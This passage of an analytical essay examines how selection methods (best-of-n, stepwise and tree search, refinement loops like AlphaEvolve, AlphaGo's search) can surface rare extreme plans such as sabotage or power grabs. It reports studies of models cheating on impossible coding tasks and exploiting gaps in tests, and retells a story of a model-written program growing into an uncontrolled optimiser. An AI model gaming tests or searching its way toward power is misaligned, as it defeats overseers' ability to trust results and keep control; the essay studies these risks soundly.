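A commenter on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* replied that the number of dangerous plans might still be the best simple explanation of what goes wrong. The commenter compared this to two equal gas containers joined by a sliding door. Closing the door will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door very quickly could do it, but that doesn't make the simple explanation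 wrong. The commenter left open whether AI is similar. Turner's essay allows for a weaker claim of this kind, that optimising hard for success might by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a person who would find money useful for many goals wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but Thorstad finds that the leading arguments show only that power would be useful. As evidence that language models weigh other values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

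A model's answers about such cases may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' answers to written dilemmas with their behaviour on impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 dilemmas but cheated in 86% of 120 task attempts. The comparison covered only five models, and cheating in a test is far less serious than seizing power, but the results make a refusal in conversation weak evidence of how a model will behave under pressure to succeed.

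Impossible tasks are also a real example of the limiting case of Bayes' rule in which s is zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every success was a cheat. The success rate still depended on the prompt. On one set of tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with a prompt telling it to stop and explain any flawed tests.

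In another experiment by Zhong and colleagues, models could flag a task for human attention and stop. This option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on impossible software repairs from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. These results fit the theory well, because permission to fail removes some of the pressure to select a plan merely because it passes, while repeated attempts add to that pressure.

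Phan and colleagues found that more recent models differed widely in how often they cheated on tasks designed to look achievable. Each task gave the agent an opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing another person's answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. A low rate shows only that an agent rarely took the opportunities the researchers planted. But every agent had similar opportunities, so the difference supports Turner's claim that the choice of plan depends on the system as well as the task.

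### Veedrac's story of a plan that starts a search

A plan can also lead to a much larger search than the one that selected it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 story by the LessWrong user Veedrac, is about a language model that only predicts text and has no memory, goals of its own or ability to act. When a user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model outputs a suggestion to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short program.

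The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The model can write this program without any hidden motive if it has learned that language models can turn ideas into code and that a helpful expert would suggest using one.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might crash, or place a few unwanted orders. Or one of its copies might detect that the copies are badly coordinated and rewrite the program to keep track of time and results. Better-coordinated branches could then shut down the others, until the whole system became a powerful paperclip optimiser. The underlying model would be no smarter than before, and no part of its training would have aimed at this result. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being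 very good at finding answers that work, and that agents are one of the most effective answers.

A commenter on Bensinger's essay similarly suggested that most short plans for a very hard goal would amount to running some program and following its output. The commenter thought this made the argument nearly circular, because the plan already contains the dangerous AI. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how a random plan does harm.

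The story doesn't show that the harmful outcome is likely. That outcome requires many generated programs to work together without errors, and the user's refusal to run the first one is enough to prevent it. But the story does show that it is hard to decide which plans count as extreme. The program's text contains no mention of seizing power, so a scorer that reads only the text might treat it as harmless automation. Programs that call a language model repeatedly are also common now, so this kind of plan is no longer in the tail of the distribution.

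The quantilizer's limit on expected harm still applies, provided that the harm counted for a plan includes everything the plan sets in motion. The limit on the number of samples is easier to evade. If the first program makes 1,000 further requests and each returns the best of 1,000 plans, the system draws a million plans after the user has approved only one. The model also writes the later prompts, which may produce extreme plans more often than the user's original question does.

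## Tree search and repeated refinement

A system that selects after every step of a plan can reach much rarer plans than one that selects only among finished plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps. Drawing 40 finished plans and keeping the best can make a plan at most 40 times as likely. If the system instead draws four candidates for each step and keeps the best before moving on, it also makes 40 draws, but it can make a complete plan up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely. It also produces less text, since 40 single steps are only as long as four full plans.

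Tree search builds a plan in stages, scores the unfinished versions and continues from the better ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat champion Go players, used an elaborate form of it. The ten-step example is close to the simplest form, because it keeps only one unfinished plan at a time.

### How the factors multiply

Best-of-n can make each step at most n times as likely, and the factors for the steps multiply, so over k steps the limit is

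amplification factor ≤ n^k

A plan gets close to this limit only if its unfinished versions score highly at every step. Selection multiplies the probability of a rare step by n·u^(n−1), where u is the step's score quantile among the possible next steps. This is the same formula as for a whole plan. With four candidates, the factor is 4 for a step at the very top, 0.5 for one at the median and 0.004 for one at the 10th percentile. If nine steps of a ten-step plan are at the very top and one is at the 10th percentile, the plan's factor falls from about a million to about a thousand. A scorer that rewards visible progress will usually drop a plan that begins with a large investment, while one that predicts the final result well may keep it.

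The plan's rarity also has to be spread over many steps. The table compares two plans that each have a probability of about one in a million and that the scorer always ranks first.

| Where the rarity lies | Chance of selection, best of 40 finished plans | Chance of selection, best of 4 at each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten steps has a probability of one in four | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| One step has a probability of one in a million, and the rest are certain | 0.004% | 0.0004% |

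Stepwise selection does worse on the second plan because it has only four chances to draw the rare step. In the contract example, sabotage is a single unusual idea, so four candidates per step would hardly ever include it. Stepwise selection would be more likely to find a plan to gain improper influence over the buyer through a long series of small favours, because each favour looks fairly ordinary.

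Kwa's brick-laying game shows that stepwise selection can also be the safer method. When the operator was clumsy and Kwa kept only successful sequences, 60% of the 65-brick towers involved a killing. A system that drew 16 candidate actions at each step and ranked normal bricks highest would finish this tower about half the time, using 1,040 draws. Stepwise selection is poor at finding a single very rare action such as killing, because choosing among 16 candidates makes it at most 16 times as likely at each step. Even if the scorer ranked killing highest, the total risk would be about one in 10¹⁷.

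### Selecting block by block

Beirami and colleagues analysed stepwise selection under the name blockwise best-of-n. The model writes n versions of the next block of text, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until the text ends. They proved that the KL divergence from the reference distribution is at most

average number of blocks × (log n − (n − 1)/n)

For ten blocks with four versions each, the average shift is at most 6.4 nats. Best-of-n on finished plans would need about 1,600 samples to reach the same limit. An average shift of 6.4 nats makes a typical chosen plan about 580 times as likely as it was before selection, though one particular plan can become up to a million times as likely.

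The theorem holds for any way of scoring unfinished text, but good results need a score that predicts how the finished text will turn out. Beirami and colleagues cite earlier work in which blockwise selection achieved a similar balance between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows why length matters so much, using a simplified model in which steps are independent and a plan's score is the average of its steps' scores. Suppose half of all candidate steps are good and we want a plan with at least 70% good steps. Choosing the better of two candidates at each step gives 75% good steps on average, however long the plan is. Sampling whole plans takes about 25,000 attempts to find a good enough plan of 100 steps and about 10³⁷ for one of 1,000 steps, because the share of good steps in a long plan is rarely far from half.

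The paper concedes that neither assumption is realistic for language models. Real steps depend on one another, and one bad step can make a plan fail. Stepwise selection also requires a score at every step, which can take a lot of resources.

### Taylor's repeated games

Taylor showed that the quantilizer's limit on expected harm compounds in the same way. For example, a system might play two separate games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and winning that amount. The reference distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is one eighth. If the system quantilizes the pair as a single decision, it picks at random among the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, but if it quantilizes each game separately, it always picks two numbers above 0.875.

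Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. This happens with probability 1/64 in the reference distribution, 1/8 if the system quantilizes the pair, and 1 if it quantilizes each game separately. Quantilizing the pair therefore multiplies the expected harm by 8, which is within the original limit, while quantilizing each game separately multiplies it by 64. In general, k separate decisions raise the limit from 1/q to (1/q)^k.

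This problem would disappear if the total harm were always the sum of the harms from each choice. Selection would then multiply the harm from each choice by at most 1/q, and therefore the total as well. Taylor's second example shows why it is dangerous to assume this. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and both choices are equally likely in the reference distribution. Another computer writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a program after a million bits.

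If the trades happened to spell out the code of a hostile AI, the result could be catastrophic even though no single trade did any harm. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as in the reference distribution, so someone who added up the harms of the individual trades would conclude that the trading program was at most twice as harmful as random trading. But the whole sequence has a probability of one in 2^1,000,000 under random trading.

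Taylor thought separate quantilizing was usually safe and didn't expect it to produce such a sequence. The open problem was to find an assumption about harm that would permit separate quantilizing while still ruling out the trading program. This problem matters for power grabs because money, access and allies may each be harmless but cause harm in combination, and a scorer for an ambitious goal could rate all of them highly.

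A developer could restore a fixed limit by dividing the permitted factor among the steps, but this allows little selection at each step. A total factor of about 1,000 allows best-of-two at each of ten steps. Over 100 steps, the same factor allows selection to make each step only 7% more likely.

### Putting the winner into the next prompt

In iterated refinement, the system samples several finished plans, scores them, puts the best into the next prompt and asks the model to improve on it. The model stays the same, but each new prompt gives it a new reference distribution. Within a round, best-of-n can still make a plan at most n times as likely. This doesn't usefully limit how much more likely a plan can become than it was under the first prompt, because a plan that was almost impossible then may be likely by the tenth round.

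Suppose that, in the contract example, one revision in 100 makes a plan slightly more underhand and slightly more likely to win, and that sabotage is five such changes away from an honest bid. Five random revisions would produce sabotage once in ten billion tries. Without anyone asking for sabotage, a system that draws 100 revisions per round and keeps the most underhand one would reach it in five rounds about 10% of the time. Over ten rounds, or 1,000 draws, it would succeed 88% of the time if no round undid an earlier change.

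After a few rounds, the prompt consists largely of text that the model wrote and the scorer selected, so there is less reason to expect the next plan to resemble a human proposal. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, makes the direction of change explicit in the prompt. It lists two earlier programs in order of score, labels them as successive versions, and has the model write the next version.

### What refinement loops have found

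Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch on the cap set problem. The aim is to find as many points as possible in a grid with three values per dimension, with no three on a line. FunSearch evolved a short program that decides which point to add next, and scored each version by the size of the set it produced. With about a million samples per result, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. The paper puts the number of possibilities at around 3^1,600, too many to check one by one.

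*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that rewrites files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

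The number of samples can greatly understate the amount of search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a construction instead of writing the construction directly. One sample from the language model could then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. A limit on selection's reach based on the number of samples applies to the choice of search program but not to what that program finds.

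Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. On one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve failed to find a known construction. After Georgiev and colleagues told it what size was possible, it found several constructions of that size. They judged that the system excelled at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. This is evidence that refinement can reach rare combinations of familiar ideas, which may be all an extreme plan requires.

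Three papers extended the method in 2026. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* applied it to finding matrices with as many ones as possible that avoid certain patterns. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush used teams of agents to improve algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. In *AgentDiscover*, coding agents query the record of past attempts and apply their own selection rules, whereas AlphaEvolve's designers fixed the search loop in advance. If the agents control the search, a developer can't calculate n^k beforehand.

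These successes don't prove that compounding selection was necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The other method showed the model random earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring higher-scoring ones, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

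When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem to allow a wider range of solutions, the change improved every method's results by more than search alone had. AlphaEvolve still did much better than independent sampling on one problem, fitting 593 spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, compared with 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refinement.

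Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested how best to divide a budget between independent runs and rounds of refinement. They gave three search strategies 40 runs of 200 rounds each on five tasks. With a tenth of that budget, on a task of scheduling work for language-model servers, one strategy did best with four runs of 196 rounds and another with 36 runs of 22. More rounds often stopped helping well before a run ended, but the limit n^k grows with every round, so it can be a very poor guide to what a real loop will achieve.

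### Searching over ideas before code

A system can also reach unusual plans by changing how it proposes them. In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025) introduced PlanSearch, which prompts a model for three to six observations about a programming problem, then uses each observation and each pair of observations to prompt for more. The model turns the results into strategies, proposes an alternative to each after being told that the first idea is wrong, and only then writes code.

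With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PlanSearch found a correct program within 200 attempts for 77.0% of problems in LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Ordinary repeated sampling from the same model solved 55.6% with 200 attempts and 40.3% with one. A problem counted as solved under both methods if any attempt was correct, so the advantage didn't come from a better scorer.

Wang and colleagues had a smaller model write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs for each sketch. For most sketches, either nearly all of the programs were correct or nearly none were, which suggests that success depends largely on the idea. An idea that is rare in ordinary sampling can therefore have a high chance of success once a prompt contains it. So 200 attempts could make an extreme plan more than 200 times as likely as it was under the original prompt, even if the system never scores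 an unfinished plan.

### Cheap tests and plans in the social world

The systems that made these discoveries had a fast, nearly exact automatic test. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose problems that are "easy to evaluate" but hard to solve. A computer can quickly check that no three points of a proposed cap set lie on a line, so a wrong answer fails however persuasive it is. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

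A useful test also gives credit for partial progress, which stepwise selection requires too. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead of just counting the ones that touched, and found that this made the search faster and more successful. Writing such a test can be harder than running the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

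Small gaps in a test can spoil the result. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions as quickly as possible, but the test didn't check that the schedule included all of them. The best program scheduled one transaction, skipped the other 99, and scored more than four times as high as any previous result. The search strategy that produced it found this trick in only two of 40 runs, so a researcher who ran it once would have had a 95% chance of missing it. Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit tests that checked a condition only at selected points.

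Plans in the social world rarely have an easy and exact test. Whether a bid wins a contract depends on how the buyer and the rival react, and the firm can submit it only once. An attempt to seize power would be slower and harder to test, and a failure would warn the people who could stop the next one. A system could instead score plans with a simulator or another model's judgement, but it would then search for plans that score well, and each round would give it another chance to find one whose score is mistakenly high.

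Games are an intermediate case. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), AlphaEvolve designed algorithms that learn to play against opponents. The score measured how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the resulting strategy. A computer can calculate this because the games, unlike politics and business, have fixed rules and a known set of moves.

Some parts of a social plan can still be tested well. A company can show thousands of versions of an advertisement to different people and count the responses, and a programmer can run software to see whether it works. A refinement loop could therefore produce very good components while still evaluating the whole plan poorly. Better simulations of how people and institutions respond would narrow that gap.

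## Go programs that search over human moves

AlphaGo took its candidate moves from a model of human play and still chose some moves that people almost never make. It is a well-documented case of a system picking a rare option because the option scored well, and one can partly separate what human data, search and further training each contributed. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player with more territory wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation.

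### AlphaGo's networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its policy network learned to imitate human moves from about 28 million positions in online games between strong players. The network gives every legal move a probability, much as a language model does for the next token. On positions it hadn't seen, the top choice of the best version of the network matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work.

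AlphaGo played with a smaller network that had 55.4% accuracy. The more accurate network won 69% of games against it when neither used search, but only 5% when both did. The larger network took about 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, so the search could examine far fewer positions.

A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it played in games it won more likely. The resulting network, no longer trained to imitate people, beat the original in more than 80% of games.

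The third network, the value network, estimates who is winning. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game. In each game, the imitation network played the opening moves, the program made one legal move completely at random, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. Its training therefore included the results of many moves that no strong player would consider.

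### How an unlikely move gains visits

The tree search runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path of moves to a position at the edge of the tree. The program scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a faster and cruder imitation network plays the game to the end. The program then uses the score to update the average value of every move on the path.

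At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of Q + u. Q is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and u is a bonus:

u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's prior probability from the imitation network. N is the number of earlier simulations that played a move from this position, n is the number that played this move, and c is a constant, set to 5 in AlphaGo. The bonus steers early simulations toward moves that people would play. It shrinks as n grows, so the move's value gradually matters more than its prior.

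Suppose the ordinary moves all look even (Q = 0) and untried moves also start at Q = 0. The ordinary moves then collect visits in proportion to their priors, and each has a bonus of about c/√N. An untried move has a bonus of c × P × √N, which is larger once N exceeds 1/P. The search therefore first tries a one-in-10,000 move after about 10,000 simulations, which is also the average number of independent draws needed to sample that move once.

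After that first visit, the search behaves very differently from sampling. The table shows how many visits the rare move receives, assuming that every visit gives the same estimate of its value:

| Simulations so far | Rare move has a 45% chance of winning | 50% chance | 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 1 | about 4 | about 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 10 | about 84,000 |

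If the rare move looks slightly better than the others, it receives nearly all of the next 30,000 simulations. In a real search, those simulations would explore the opponent's best replies, and the search would stop visiting the move if its estimate fell. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which Silver, Huang and colleagues describe as less sensitive to outliers than playing the move with the highest value. One lucky evaluation isn't enough for a move to be chosen, so the rule gives some protection against the winner's curse.

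The search first tries a rare move sooner when the ordinary moves are doing badly. If the ordinary moves have a 55% chance of winning, the search first tries the one-in-10,000 move after about 58,000 simulations, compared with about 1,700 if they have a 45% chance. These figures illustrate the formula and don't reconstruct a real search, partly because AlphaGo also rescaled the network's probabilities before using them.

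### Human proposals and a self-taught scorer

The search worked better with priors from the imitation network than with those from the stronger self-play network. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume that this is because people "select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This explanation fits the formula, because a network that puts 99.9% of its probability on one move leaves only 0.1% for all the others, so the search is slow to correct the network when that move is bad.

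AlphaGo was stronger when its value network, which scores positions, was trained on the self-play network's games rather than the imitation network's. The best combination was therefore human-like move proposals and a value network trained on play that was no longer human-like.

In a tournament between variants of AlphaGo, the full version was rated 2,890. The rating dropped to 2,077 when a much simpler model supplied the priors, a gap at which the full version would win about 99% of games. The imitation network playing alone, without search or a value network, was rated 1,517. Human-like proposals didn't keep AlphaGo's final choices human-like, but they were a large part of its strength, which suggests that developers may have practical reasons to keep a reference distribution human-like.

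### Where move 37 came from

In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a familiar way of pressing on an opponent's stone, but played one line further from the edge than usual. One professional commentator thought it was a mistake, and Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), David Silver, who led the project, checked the program's calculations after the game and found that it had estimated a one in 10,000 probability that a human would play the move. Silver explained that the program uses such probabilities to guide which moves it considers. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of a documentary about the match, includes a similar first-person account. The figure almost certainly came from the imitation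 network, because that network supplies the priors for the search. It is an estimate for one position and does not measure how likely AlphaGo itself was to choose the move.

One in 10,000 is also less extraordinary than it sounds. If 200 of the legal moves in a position each had that probability, a person would play one of them 2% of the time, or about once in 50 turns. Google DeepMind also gives a probability of one in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it. A person can therefore play a move that is very improbable under a model of human play.

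Search let AlphaGo choose move 37 despite its low prior, but the move also needed a high value. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that this value must have come from self-play, since the rollouts imitated human moves. Self-play was probably the main source, but not certainly, because rollouts of human-like moves can still end in wins, and searching further ahead can reveal an advantage that the value network missed at first.

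AlphaGo Lee's training makes self-play an even more likely source. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, and that the team repeated this process several times. Earlier searches had therefore already influenced the value network used in the match, so one can't neatly divide the credit between search and training.

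Training can make such a move an obvious candidate. In a comment on *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a strong Go program that learns from self-play, reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. By the 1/P rule, a search would first try a move with that prior after about four simulations instead of 10,000. The developer considers the move a matter of whole-board judgement, because it involves no critical tactics for a deep search to solve. This shows that a move can be rare in one network's distribution and common in another's, but KataGo is a different program, so it doesn't show what AlphaGo Lee's search did.

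AlphaGo Zero, introduced by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned entirely without human games. After each search, training moved the network's probabilities toward the moves the search had ranked highest, and the next search started from the improved network. Training thus stored in the network much of what a search would otherwise have had to find during the game. Without search during play, the network eventually reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search.

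Accounts also differ on how good move 37 was. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. The KataGo developer says that modern programs evaluate the game as about equally balanced before and after the move, and that other moves were about equally good. The developer's account is more reliable on this point because it rests on much stronger programs. Move 37 is good evidence that a system can choose a move that its model of human play rates as very unlikely, but weaker evidence that the best option was far outside human play.

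Strong programs have since made some opening patterns popular among human players and driven others out of use, according to comments on the same page. The KataGo developer thinks fast feedback on mistakes has probably helped players more than any particular new strategy. A model of human moves from 2016 may therefore underestimate how often people now play some of the moves that programs prefer.

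### Search that stays close to human play

Search can also make a program stronger while keeping it close to its human model. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a method called piKL, which penalises the search according to the KL divergence between its choices and those of a network that imitates people. In chess and Go, the penalised search won more than 85% of games against the imitation network alone. It also predicted human moves better, which makes sense because people look ahead too.

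The paper also reports tests on a no-message version of Diplomacy, a strategy game of alliances and betrayals. One form of the method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and won 1.4 times as often against the best existing programs. Another form beat ordinary search while staying much closer to human play. So a system can gain a lot from selection without relying on moves that people almost never make, perhaps by avoiding blunders that people ordinarily make.

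How well such a penalty limits rare moves depends on its strength. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from human play, the ideal compromise is the tilted distribution from soft best-of-n, which weights each move's human probability by

e^(Q/λ)

If a move that people play once in 10,000 times had a value 0.1 higher than every alternative, or about five percentage points in the chance of winning, the program would choose it 0.07% of the time at λ = 0.05 and 69% of the time at λ = 0.01. More simulations would change these figures only by changing the estimated values. In AlphaGo's search, by contrast, the influence of the prior fades as simulations accumulate.

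Staying close to human behavior matters more in driving than in Go, because cars share the road with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers through self-play. A driver gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. They point out that self-play in a game with one winner and one loser leads to strong play against any opponent, but on a shared road it can produce habits that work only among copies of the same driver.

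To prevent this, they first trained a network to imitate a small amount of human driving, then penalised the self-play driver for departing from it. They tested the results among recorded human traffic:

| Driver | Human data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
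| Self-play with a human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

Adding just half an hour of human driving to about 60 years of simulated driving made a large difference. However, the drivers trained with those 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of cases, compared with 0.6% for self-play alone. The recorded cars also followed fixed paths and couldn't react, so the test measures only part of what driving among people requires.

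The method is less suited to preventing rare actions. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and Cornelisse and colleagues average over what the human model would do. Their penalty is therefore large when the driver stops doing things that people do, but small when it occasionally does something that people never do. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.01 nats to their penalty. In the opposite order it would add about 0.08, and far more if the human probability were closer to zero. The order also matters for similar penalties on language models.

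### How far the analogy with plans extends

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues let AlphaGo Zero's search consider every legal move, including a usually self-destructive kind that earlier programs had ruled out. But the program ran only 1,600 simulations per move during training, so a search could still end before trying a move with a low prior. To give every legal move a chance of being tried, they mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%.

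Nobody can list every possible plan the way a program can list every legal move in Go. A system that samples from a language model never scores a plan it hasn't drawn, however good that plan is. Developers could ask for unusual ideas or add randomness, but most random changes to a text produce nonsense. A random legal move in Go, by contrast, always leads to a position that the program can evaluate. The reference distribution is therefore a stronger barrier to finding plans that people rarely propose than AlphaGo's priors were to finding rare moves.

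Go also has a perfect simulator, because its rules determine the exact position after any sequence of moves and the winner of any finished game. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in about three days and learned from the result of each one. A system planning a power grab could practise only in an imperfect simulation of people and institutions.

AlphaGo had the exact rules of Go, but it still misjudged some positions. In Coconote's transcript, members of the team say they knew before the match that the program could be "completely delusional" about whether its stones were safe, but they couldn't fix this in time. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78, a rare one, led to a position that the program misjudged. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning then fell sharply, it made a series of obvious mistakes, and it lost. People resisting a power grab could surprise a planning system in the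 same way, and they wouldn't have to stay within fixed rules.

AlphaGo also had an unusually clear goal, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would give up territory to make a narrow win safer. Ignoring everything outside the goal is harmless in Go, where only the result matters, but not in cases like the contract example, where the score left out the harm.

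Hassabis lists formal proofs and algorithm design among the areas where Google DeepMind has applied ideas from AlphaGo. Results in both can be checked exactly and automatically, unlike most plans for gaining power over people.

A Go player can win without the opponent's cooperation, but someone who seizes power usually needs many people to help, obey or at least not resist. In this respect a power grab is partly like driving, where strategies that work among copies of one program can fail among people. So there is some reason to expect that very unfamiliar plans for seizing power would fail more often than unfamiliar Go moves, and that the workable ones would use methods people already understand. If so, the rarest plans would be less of a concern than the more familiar ones that a human-like model can already propose.

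## Near-duplicate samples and the effective number of tries

A thousand samples from a post-trained model may contain only a handful of different ideas, but the best-of-n figures were calculated as if every draw were a fresh try. Near-duplicates make it harder to estimate an average from many draws. They don't stop a system from finding one rare plan, so they don't necessarily make selection much weaker than those figures suggest.

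### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have a similar problem. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from different households, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the standard correction to language models. If the results of any two draws have a correlation of ρ on average, the number of independent draws that would be worth as much is

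effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.05, then 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Drawing more hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

Some measured correlations are much larger. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), ten models wrote groups of four answers to the same prompt. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.67, so four answers were worth between 3.7 and 1.3 independent ones. For the model with the highest correlation, all four answers got the same score 73% of the time, compared with an expected 20% if they had been independent.

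Much of this correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, since a model tends to get all four answers right on an easy prompt and all four wrong on a hard one. Bay and Yearick separated this effect from any additional correlation between answers to the same problem. They used records of a small Llama model that answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times per session, in five sessions. Differences in difficulty produced a correlation of about 0.40, while the additional correlation was only about 0.0007.

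Draws from one prompt are nearly independent because the sampler starts again each time. They look alike because the distribution is narrow. For a typical problem, the 256 answers had about as much variety as 13 equally common answers. Draws are more dependent if they share more than the prompt, as when PlanSearch writes many programs from one sketch.

### Why the formula doesn't limit the search for a rare plan

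Effective sample size measures how precisely a set of draws estimates an average. Coverage, the chance that at least one draw is of the kind sought, depends on how the probability varies between prompts. The table compares three cases in which a single draw has an average chance of about 0.1% of being an extreme plan:

| Chance of an extreme plan in one draw | Coverage, n = 100 | Coverage, n = 100,000 | Effective sample size, n = 100,000 |
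|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every prompt | 9.5% | practically 100% | 100,000 |
| 10% for one prompt in 100, zero for the rest | 1.0% | 1.0% | about 10 |
| 10% for one prompt in 100, 0.001% for the rest | 1.1% | 64% | about 10 |

Again, the average risk across prompts can be low while the risk on a particular prompt is high. With 100 draws, the system is almost certain to find an extreme plan for the one risky prompt in 100.

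At n = 100, the formula seems to work for uneven risks. It gives an effective sample size of about 9, and nine independent tries at 0.1% each would find an extreme plan about 0.9% of the time, close to the true figure. At n = 100,000, it fails badly if the other prompts carry even a tiny risk. The effective sample size is then about 10, and ten independent tries would find an extreme plan about 1% of the time, but the system finds one 64% of the time.

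Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average, differences between prompts can only lower coverage. But coverage keeps rising with n until it reaches the share of prompts for which the chance isn't zero, and 1/ρ does not limit it. They also analysed records of two Llama 3 models attempting mathematics problems 10,000 times each. For estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent observations, yet coverage reached 98% to 100%.

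For a single prompt, the chance of drawing an extreme plan therefore depends only on n and the plan's probability p under that prompt, whether the ordinary plans contain two distinct ideas or 200.

Less variety among ordinary plans can even help an extreme plan win. Suppose ordinary plans score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, so the best of 1,000 scores about 82. An extreme plan that scores 70 would usually lose. If post-training narrows the standard deviation to 2 without raising the average, the best ordinary plan scores only about 56, and the extreme plan wins whenever the system draws it. Post-training usually raises the average as well, which makes it harder for the extreme plan to win.

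### How much variety post-training removes

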